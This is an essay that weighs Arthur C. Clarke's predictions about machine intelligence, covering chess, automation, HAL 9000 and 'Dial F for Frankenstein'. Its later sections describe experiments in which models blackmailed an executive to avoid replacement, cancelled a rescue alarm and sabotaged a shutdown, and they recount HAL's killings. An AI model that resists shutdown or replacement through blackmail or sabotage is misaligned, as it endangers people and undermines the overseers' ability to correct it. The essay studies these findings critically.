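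Clarke's consolation is weaker, because it rests on a poor comparison. "We superseded the Cro-Magnon and Neanderthal men", he says, and presumably we are an improvement. But Cro-Magnons were early modern humans, the same species as us, and Neanderthals were mostly a separate branch that disappeared as our ancestors spread. It is hard to see why a Neanderthal would have felt privileged to be superseded. Someone who cares more about intelligence than about any particular species might still agree with Clarke, and no later event could settle whether they are right.

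The broadcast's other predictions have a mixed record. Many office workers can now do their jobs from Bali, as he expected. He said surgeons in Edinburgh might one day operate on patients in New Zealand. In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg, though such operations are still rare. According to The Marginalian's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts the Future in 1964, Gets It Oddly Right* (2011), he thought that when that day came, cities would no longer make sense as meeting places and people would travel only for pleasure. Instead, the share of the world's people who live in cities has risen from about a third to more than half. Nobody has bred the servant apes he imagined, which he joked would form a trade union, according to Open Culture's *Sci-Fi Writer Arthur C. Clarke Predicts the Future in 1964*.

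### Chess, and machines that improve themselves

"The Mind of the Machine" contains Clarke's most detailed claims about what would follow once machines could think. He began with chess. While he was writing, a computer in California was playing one in Moscow, and both were playing badly. But he said no one really doubted that a computer would eventually be world champion, and that when this happened the die-hards would reply that "chess doesn't involve real thinking".

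The first half came true in substance in 1997, although the official title still belongs to a human. Clarke was also right that people would go on playing chess among themselves. As for the die-hards, an essay from about 1990 in the archive of the art and technology festival Ars Electronica already listed chess among the "very narrow areas of rational thought" in which computers roughly equalled people. Clarke came close to joining the die-hards, since he still called most computers morons after Deep Blue's victory. Their retort is more reasonable than he allowed, because Deep Blue could beat Kasparov and do almost nothing else. The match therefore showed that people had been wrong to treat chess as a test of general intelligence.

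Clarke next claimed that machines would improve themselves as soon as they became intelligent. He predicted "a kind of chain reaction" in which ultraintelligent machines would replace merely intelligent ones within a few computer generations, each perhaps only months long.

He drew on I. J. Good for this. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had written that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. In his 1965 version, quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, he added that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine must surpass people at that too. The argument is weakest on speed, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. If the difficulty grows as fast as the designers' ability,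 progress continues without an explosion.

AI can now do part of the work of building AI. TechRadar reported in 2026 that AI was already better than human workers at tasks such as coding, which is much of the work of building AI systems. But researchers also have to decide what to try and interpret the results, and skill at coding doesn't show that a machine can do that.

Clarke expected machines to become intelligent before they began improving themselves. He was right that machines would help build better machines, but they started doing so while they still fell short of people in many ways. It is not yet known whether this will lead to an intelligence explosion.

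### Professional skills and "full unemployment"

Clarke called fears about automation and jobs "both well grounded and premature". By 1968 automation had created more work than it had destroyed, and he suspected this might stay true for some decades. But long before the late twenty-first century, he wrote, the abilities of the average and even the superior person would be "as unsalable in the market place as his muscle power". The few jobs that would last longer were all outside the office, such as handyman, gardener, construction worker and fisherman.

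Early signs suggest that Clarke had the order right. TechRadar reports that companies selling AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, have aimed them at desk work such as customer service. General-purpose robots are still being tested. This is evidence about what machines can do, but it doesn't show how many people have lost work to them, and office skills are still saleable.

His explanation was half wrong. He said these manual jobs need mobility, dexterity and adaptability, because no two tasks are the same, but "not a high degree of intelligence or data-processing power". Programmers who tried to make robots do such work found that it needs a vast amount of data processing, which people don't notice because their brains do it effortlessly. The Ars Electronica essay put ordinary computers of about 1990 a million times ahead of people at arithmetic and a million times behind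 them at perception and control of movement. Clarke didn't stick to his ordering either, since in 1970 he predicted that little robots would be working around the house by 2001. In the Playboy essay he expected gardeners' real competition to come from trained apes.

Clarke concluded that societies would have to organise themselves around "full unemployment", and that many people then alive might see it. In 2026 most adults still work for a living, but the forecast could still come true, since someone born in 1968 could easily live into the 2050s. Clarke imagined every person having a right to a basic income from birth. He also imagined that governments might have to pay people to consume what automatic factories produced, though he said he didn't take this idea very seriously.

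### Would intelligent machines be friendly?

Near the end of "The Obsolescence of Man", Clarke dismisses the idea that intelligent machines must be hostile to people as so absurd that it is hardly worth refuting. He writes instead, "The higher the intelligence, the greater the degree of cooperativeness." He argues that people who imagine machines as enemies are projecting their own aggressive instincts, which they inherited from the jungle and which machines would not have. He suggests that if people and machines ever go to war, people will start it.

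The point about instincts is a good one, since nothing about being intelligent makes a machine want to fight or dominate anyone. But this shows only that machines could lack human aggression. Evolution also gave people affection, pity and a sense of fairness, and a machine that didn't inherit our aggression wouldn't automatically have these either. Clarke needs another reason to think that intelligence produces cooperation. He might have said that clever agents see the benefits of working together. That is often true of agents who need each other, but it's much less clear what a machine far more capable than any human would need from us.

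The main objection is that a machine's abilities and goals can vary independently, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence helps an agent reach its goals, whatever they are, so a more intelligent machine with a bad goal would be better at achieving it. I. J. Good saw the problem in 1959. He wrote that the intelligence explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". He evidently didn't expect intelligent machines to have that aim automatically. In 1965 he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Clarke quoted the line in 1968 without that condition.

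A machine can also do harm without being hostile, as Wiener had explained in the article Clarke quotes. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games may win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival, if the rules for victory leave out what the country really wants. Wiener wrote that people therefore have to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". He also doubted that intelligence and obedience go together, and gave the example of clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters.

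Clarke was less confident in 1968. Good had compared building an ultraintelligent machine to playing with fire, which had once helped people keep the other animals at bay. Clarke answered that this time "we may be the 'other animals'", and pointed to what had happened to them. He asked what the best human population would be in a world run by machines, and noted that zero solves many equations. He joked that if the machines decided that more than a million people amounted to an epidemic, they might order euthanasia for anyone with an IQ below 150. Such machines would have no malice. Clarke still kept the rule about cooperativeness in the 1999 edition, three decades after writing about HAL, a computer that kills most of its crew.

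## Fiction as forecast: HAL 9000 and "Dial F for Frankenstein"

Novelists often include events because the plot needs them, even if they don't expect them to happen. HAL kills most of its crew partly because *2001* needs danger on a long, quiet voyage, so the murders are weak evidence of what Clarke thought computers would do. Arb scored only Clarke's nonfiction. In the introduction that Arsov reproduces, Clarke calls a critical reading of science fiction "essential training" for anyone looking more than ten years ahead, but he doubts that more than one per cent of its readers would make reliable prophets.

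HAL is a partial exception. Garfinkel (1997) reports in *Happy Birthday, HAL* that Clarke and the film's director, Stanley Kubrick, consulted experts and tried to make the computer as advanced as they thought one could plausibly be in 2001. Clarke also treated HAL as a forecast afterwards, writing in the 1999 postscript to *Profiles* that 1992 had once "seemed a reasonable date" for such a machine.

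The 1992 date is Kubrick's. In Clarke's novel, HAL becomes operational on 12 January 1997, and MIT News' *Scientists, fans mark HAL's birthday* (1997) mentions a script that gave the year as 1991. The computer scientist David Stork prefers 1997, arguing that nobody would want a nine-year-old computer on a space mission. Clarke's postscript suggests that he found the earlier year believable too.

### What Minsky told Kubrick

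Kubrick's best-known adviser on computers was Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT. In a 2011 interview, Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, Minsky recalled that Kubrick first came to him about computer graphics, which he hoped to use for much of the film. Kubrick decided that animators were better, and artists drew the flickering displays by hand. Kubrick also asked whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. Minsky says he answered that their voices would be very good, but that he doubted they would "understand what they're saying very well".

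That would have been an excellent forecast, but Minsky recalled it some forty-five years later, and it doesn't match what he said in public at the time. Prospect (2002) quotes his 1967 prediction that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), he told *Life* in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away, though Minsky later insisted that *Life* had misquoted him. Stork, who spent hours talking with him around 1999, also writes that Minsky had expected rapid progress in making computers speak, see, reason and show common sense. Kubrick may well have got a more hopeful picture from Minsky than the one in the interview.

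Minsky doesn't seem to have had any part in making HAL a murderer. In *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, he says Kubrick wouldn't tell him the plot, so he knew little except that the film would have an intelligent machine in it. In *I created part of 2001*, he claims one visible contribution, the mechanical hands on the ship's small pods, which he sketched on the back of an envelope. IBM was also a consultant. Gizmodo reports that in August 1966 Kubrick asked his vice president whether IBM knew about the murders, and was told that IBM didn't mind as long as nobody associated it with equipment failure.

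Kubrick insisted on the lip-reading scene for dramatic effect. Clarke didn't want it in the film because he thought that a silent image of a face didn't contain enough information. As the astronaut Dave Bowman disconnects HAL, it sings "Daisy". Clarke was probably the source of the song, since he had heard a computer sing it at Bell Laboratories in 1962.

### HAL's abilities

For HAL's birthday in 1997, Stork edited *HAL's Legacy*, a book in which specialists compared HAL with real machines. *HAL Origins* reproduces several of its chapters. Stork concluded that computers had matched or passed HAL wherever a task was narrow and easy to specify, but fell far short of it in language and common sense.

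The last column below measures HAL against both birth dates, 1992 and 1997. Readers who prefer to judge HAL as of 2001, after it has had years to learn, can shift the verdicts by nine or four years respectively.

| Ability | Position in 1997 | When machines reached HAL's level | HAL's dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep Blue beat the world champion | About 1979–1983 | Too late by 9 to 18 years |
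| Recognising speech | Most products needed a pause between words | About 2017 | Too early by 20 to 25 years |
| Natural voice | Adequate for short phrases | About 2017 | Too early by 20 to 25 years |
| Conversation | Narrow subjects and canned replies | 2022–2023 | Too early by 25 to 31 years |
| Vision | A separate program for each task | About 2023 | Too early by 26 to 31 years |
| Lip-reading | A help to speech recognition in noisy rooms | Partly, from 2016 | Too early by at least 19 years |
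| Planning | Idealised problems such as stacking blocks | About 2025, for work done on a computer | Too early by 28 to 33 years |
| Running a crewed ship | Nothing close | Not yet | Too early by at least 29 years |

Chess is the only one of HAL's abilities that machines achieved earlier than the film's makers predicted. Murray Campbell, who helped build Deep Blue, guesses from the game in the film that HAL's opponent, Frank Poole, is about expert strength, a level that programs reached in 1979. By 1983 a machine played at master level. Campbell also noticed that HAL plays like a person. It sets a trap that a player of Frank's standard is likely to fall into, whereas Deep Blue chose its moves as if its opponent would always find the best reply. HAL's play looks human because Kubrick took the moves from a game between two people in Hamburg in 1913. HAL names the wrong square when it announces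 the winning line, and nobody knows whether Kubrick meant that as a clue.

To test speech recognition, Ray Kurzweil played some of Bowman's lines to his company's dictation software, which recognised "Oh, not too bad" and "Sure" without having heard Bowman's voice before. He joked that apart from the pauses between words, "we've already created HAL". But the test was easy, because it used a handful of short replies and he had trained the software on two of the phrases beforehand. Products that could take dictation without pauses appeared later that year. Software took about twenty more years to match professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls.

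Conversation was much harder. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) found that HAL's fluent answers to all sorts of questions were still beyond the best computer science. In the novel, HAL easily passes the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to credit a machine with thought if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to play a particular character. The judges picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is a short test, but language models had by then been holding long conversations with the public for more than two years.

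The specialists were too pessimistic about computer vision. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University told Garfinkel that a program could recognise a particular helmet but not helmets in general. Stork suspected that describing an arbitrary scene would be one of the last mental tasks that computers did well. By 2023 publicly available chatbots could give decent descriptions of holiday photographs, while a robot that could reliably tidy a room was still years away.

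Clarke now looks too cautious about lip-reading. Digital Trends reports that a neural network called LipNet scored 93% on a standard set of filmed sentences, compared with 52% for human experts. The test overstates the network's skill because the speakers face the camera and use about fifty words in a fixed order, whereas HAL follows an unrestricted private conversation through a window. That is still difficult, but researchers have shown that a silent face contains much more information than Clarke believed.

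Software did part of HAL's job before 2001. In May 1999, NASA's Remote Agent planned and controlled the activities of the Deep Space 1 probe for a few days, including its response to simulated faults. It could do nothing else, and nobody has yet put a general-purpose AI in charge of a crewed spacecraft. HAL's reputation for never making a mistake would be the hardest part to match. Today's models can discuss a fault, look at a photograph of it and write a repair plan, but they still make errors that no crew would accept from a life-support system.

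The film did not predict the personal computer, and its astronauts take notes with pen and paper. Stork also counts HAL's size, about that of a school bus, as a mistake, because computers got smaller. That judgement has not held up well, because although people carry small devices, the most capable AI models run in data centres much larger than HAL.

### Minds grown by a learning program

Clarke also explains how HAL was made. His essays had explained why a computer could be as powerful as a brain, but not where anyone would find the right program for it. In the novel, Minsky and I. J. Good solve this problem in the 1980s by showing how neural networks can be "generated automatically" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Marvin Minsky*). A learning program shapes the network, much as a child's brain develops. Clarke adds that nobody would ever know the precise details, which would be "millions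 of times too complex for human understanding".

This is the best forecast in the book. Engineers produce today's models by training neural networks on examples, and they can't fully explain how the models work. Clarke also had the decade about right, since David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the standard method of training networks with several layers in 1986. Clarke probably took the idea from Good, another of the film's advisers, who had written in 1959 that it might be possible to copy the brain's structure without understanding it.

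Some of the passage is wrong. Networks don't replicate themselves. Engineers choose the design, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. The details are also available, since anyone with a copy of a model can read every number in it, but people lack an explanation of what the numbers do. Crediting Minsky also turned out to be unlucky, because a year after the novel appeared he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple neural networks that helped turn researchers away from them.

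In 1997 few of the experts on HAL favored Clarke's method. Doug Lenat's company had spent more than a decade entering common-sense statements into a database called Cyc, about two million by then, and he hoped it would be making surprising discoveries by 2001. Kurzweil wanted to scan a human brain and copy it. Minsky thought the field had neglected the general principles of intelligence, and he estimated that a HAL was between 4 and 400 years away (Hubbard, *Review of HAL's Legacy*, 1997). Garfinkel predicted that machines would understand language in 10 to 30 years, which turned out to be a good guess. In 2014 Minsky was still blaming the delay on a lack of money and people, according to the BBVA Foundation's *'2001' and artificial intelligence* (2018). Money did help, but companies spent most of it on training neural networks.

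### Why HAL kills

In the novel, HAL's designers build it to report information accurately. The mission's planners then order it to hide the voyage's real purpose, which is to investigate an alien signal, from Bowman and Poole, the two astronauts who are awake. HAL can't reconcile the two demands and begins to make mistakes, such as predicting the failure of a communications part that turns out to be sound. HAL has never slept, so when people talk of disconnecting it, it takes this to mean death. It kills Poole outside the ship, and after Bowman insists on waking the three hibernating crew members, it opens the airlocks.

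In *2010: Odyssey Two*, Clarke's 1982 sequel, HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, confirms the diagnosis by blaming the contradictory instructions. He later tells HAL the truth about a manoeuvre that will probably destroy the computer, and HAL cooperates. In an essay on the series, Tim Ventura calls HAL's crisis an early "alignment failure" and says that telling HAL the truth resolves it. The novel's ending is not evidence that candour would work on a real system.

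The film doesn't explain why HAL kills. A recorded briefing reveals that HAL alone knew the mission's purpose, but nobody connects this with the murders. Kubrick told Joseph Gelmis in an interview that HAL has an emotional crisis because it can't accept evidence of its own fallibility. The explanation that HAL was given conflicting orders is therefore Clarke's. It fits badly with his rule that more intelligent machines will be more cooperative, unless one blames the people who gave the orders, as Clarke does.

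### Models that face replacement

Researchers have since put real models in similar positions. The best-known experiment, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), tested 16 models from several companies. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or uses methods that its makers did not intend. In the main test, each model handled email at a fictional firm and was instructed to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that the firm was changing direction, that an executive would replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. A few models rarely or never did. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's instructions and the firm's new direction, the models almost never attempted blackmail.

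HAL learns of the plan to disconnect it by watching a conversation that the astronauts think is private. Similarly, the models read other people's email and found the plan to shut them down. Another version of the test had a parallel to HAL's killings. The executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alarm that would bring rescuers. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Anthropic called this setup extremely contrived and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

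The conflicts are less alike, because HAL's instructions clashed with each other, whereas these models' instructions clashed with the firm's new strategy and nobody ordered them to deceive anyone. A 2025 test by Palisade Research is closer to HAL's case. It gave models a series of problems to solve and told them to allow a shutdown if one came. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 runs out of 100. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with a clearer prompt, which said that the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared. That result fits Dr Chandra's diagnosis that conflicting instructions caused HAL's breakdown. But in Anthropic's tests, plain instructions not to endanger people or misuse personal information reduced the harmful behaviour without ending it.

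The clearest difference between HAL and the blackmailing models is that HAL malfunctions before killing anyone. The models weren't malfunctioning in that sense, and many wrote out a coherent argument for blackmail before attempting it, sometimes noting that it was unethical. HAL also dreads unconsciousness. The models wrote about their goals and their replacement, but that doesn't show that they felt anything like dread.

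A more awkward objection is that the models may have learned this behavior from fiction. Their training text includes many stories about computers that turn on their operators, and decades of commentary on HAL. An experiment with a threatened AI, a secret and a deadline resembles the first half of such a story, and language models are good at continuing stories. There is some evidence for this objection. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%.

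Anthropic's data suggest that play-acting isn't the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it said it was being tested. A model that was only play-acting should, if anything, have blackmailed more often in the runs it called tests, although what a model writes is an imperfect guide to why it acts. Blackmail would also harm the victim even if the model had learned it from novels.

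The objection matters for Clarke's score because, if stories like *2001* helped teach models this behaviour, the resemblance between HAL and the models is not independent confirmation that Clarke understood how intelligent machines would go wrong. He can still take credit for the general point that a machine can become dangerous through instructions its makers thought harmless, although Wiener had already made that point in 1960.

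### "Dial F for Frankenstein"

Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein" appeared in Playboy in 1964 or 1965 (bibliographies differ). It opens on 1 December 1975, when every telephone in the world rings at once. Satellites have just linked the world's telephone exchanges into a single network. Over a meal, a group of telephone engineers work out that the network has woken up. Neurons act rather like the switches in an exchange, and the network now has more connections than a brain. The ringing was its first cry, and like a baby it begins to explore, through the equipment that the telephone lines control. The story ends badly for humanity, though the network means no harm.

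Clarke can't have expected the events of "Dial F for Frankenstein" to happen in 1975. His chart of predictions, published a few years before the story, put a "world brain" in 2100. The story's date serves the plot, so marking it as a wrong prediction would be pointless.

In "Dial F for Frankenstein", Clarke assumes that a mind appears once enough switches are connected, and people still suggest that the internet might become conscious. By that measure, this should have happened long ago. A single AI chip of the early 2020s has about 80 billion transistors, roughly the number of neurons in a human brain, and the internet connects billions of devices, yet nobody has found any sign that the network as a whole thinks. Comparing transistors with neurons may be unfair, since a transistor is much simpler. The more basic problem is that a telephone exchange only connects callers and has no way to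 strengthen the connections that lead to good answers and weaken the rest, as engineers do when they train a neural network.

Size did matter, since language models became more capable as companies gave them more connections, and some of their abilities surprised their builders. But engineers were deliberately training these networks, with more text and more computation each time. Much of that text came from the internet, so the worldwide network did help to produce machine intelligence by supplying material to learn from. Clarke himself described the better method, training a network, a few years after the story, in the passage about Minsky and Good.
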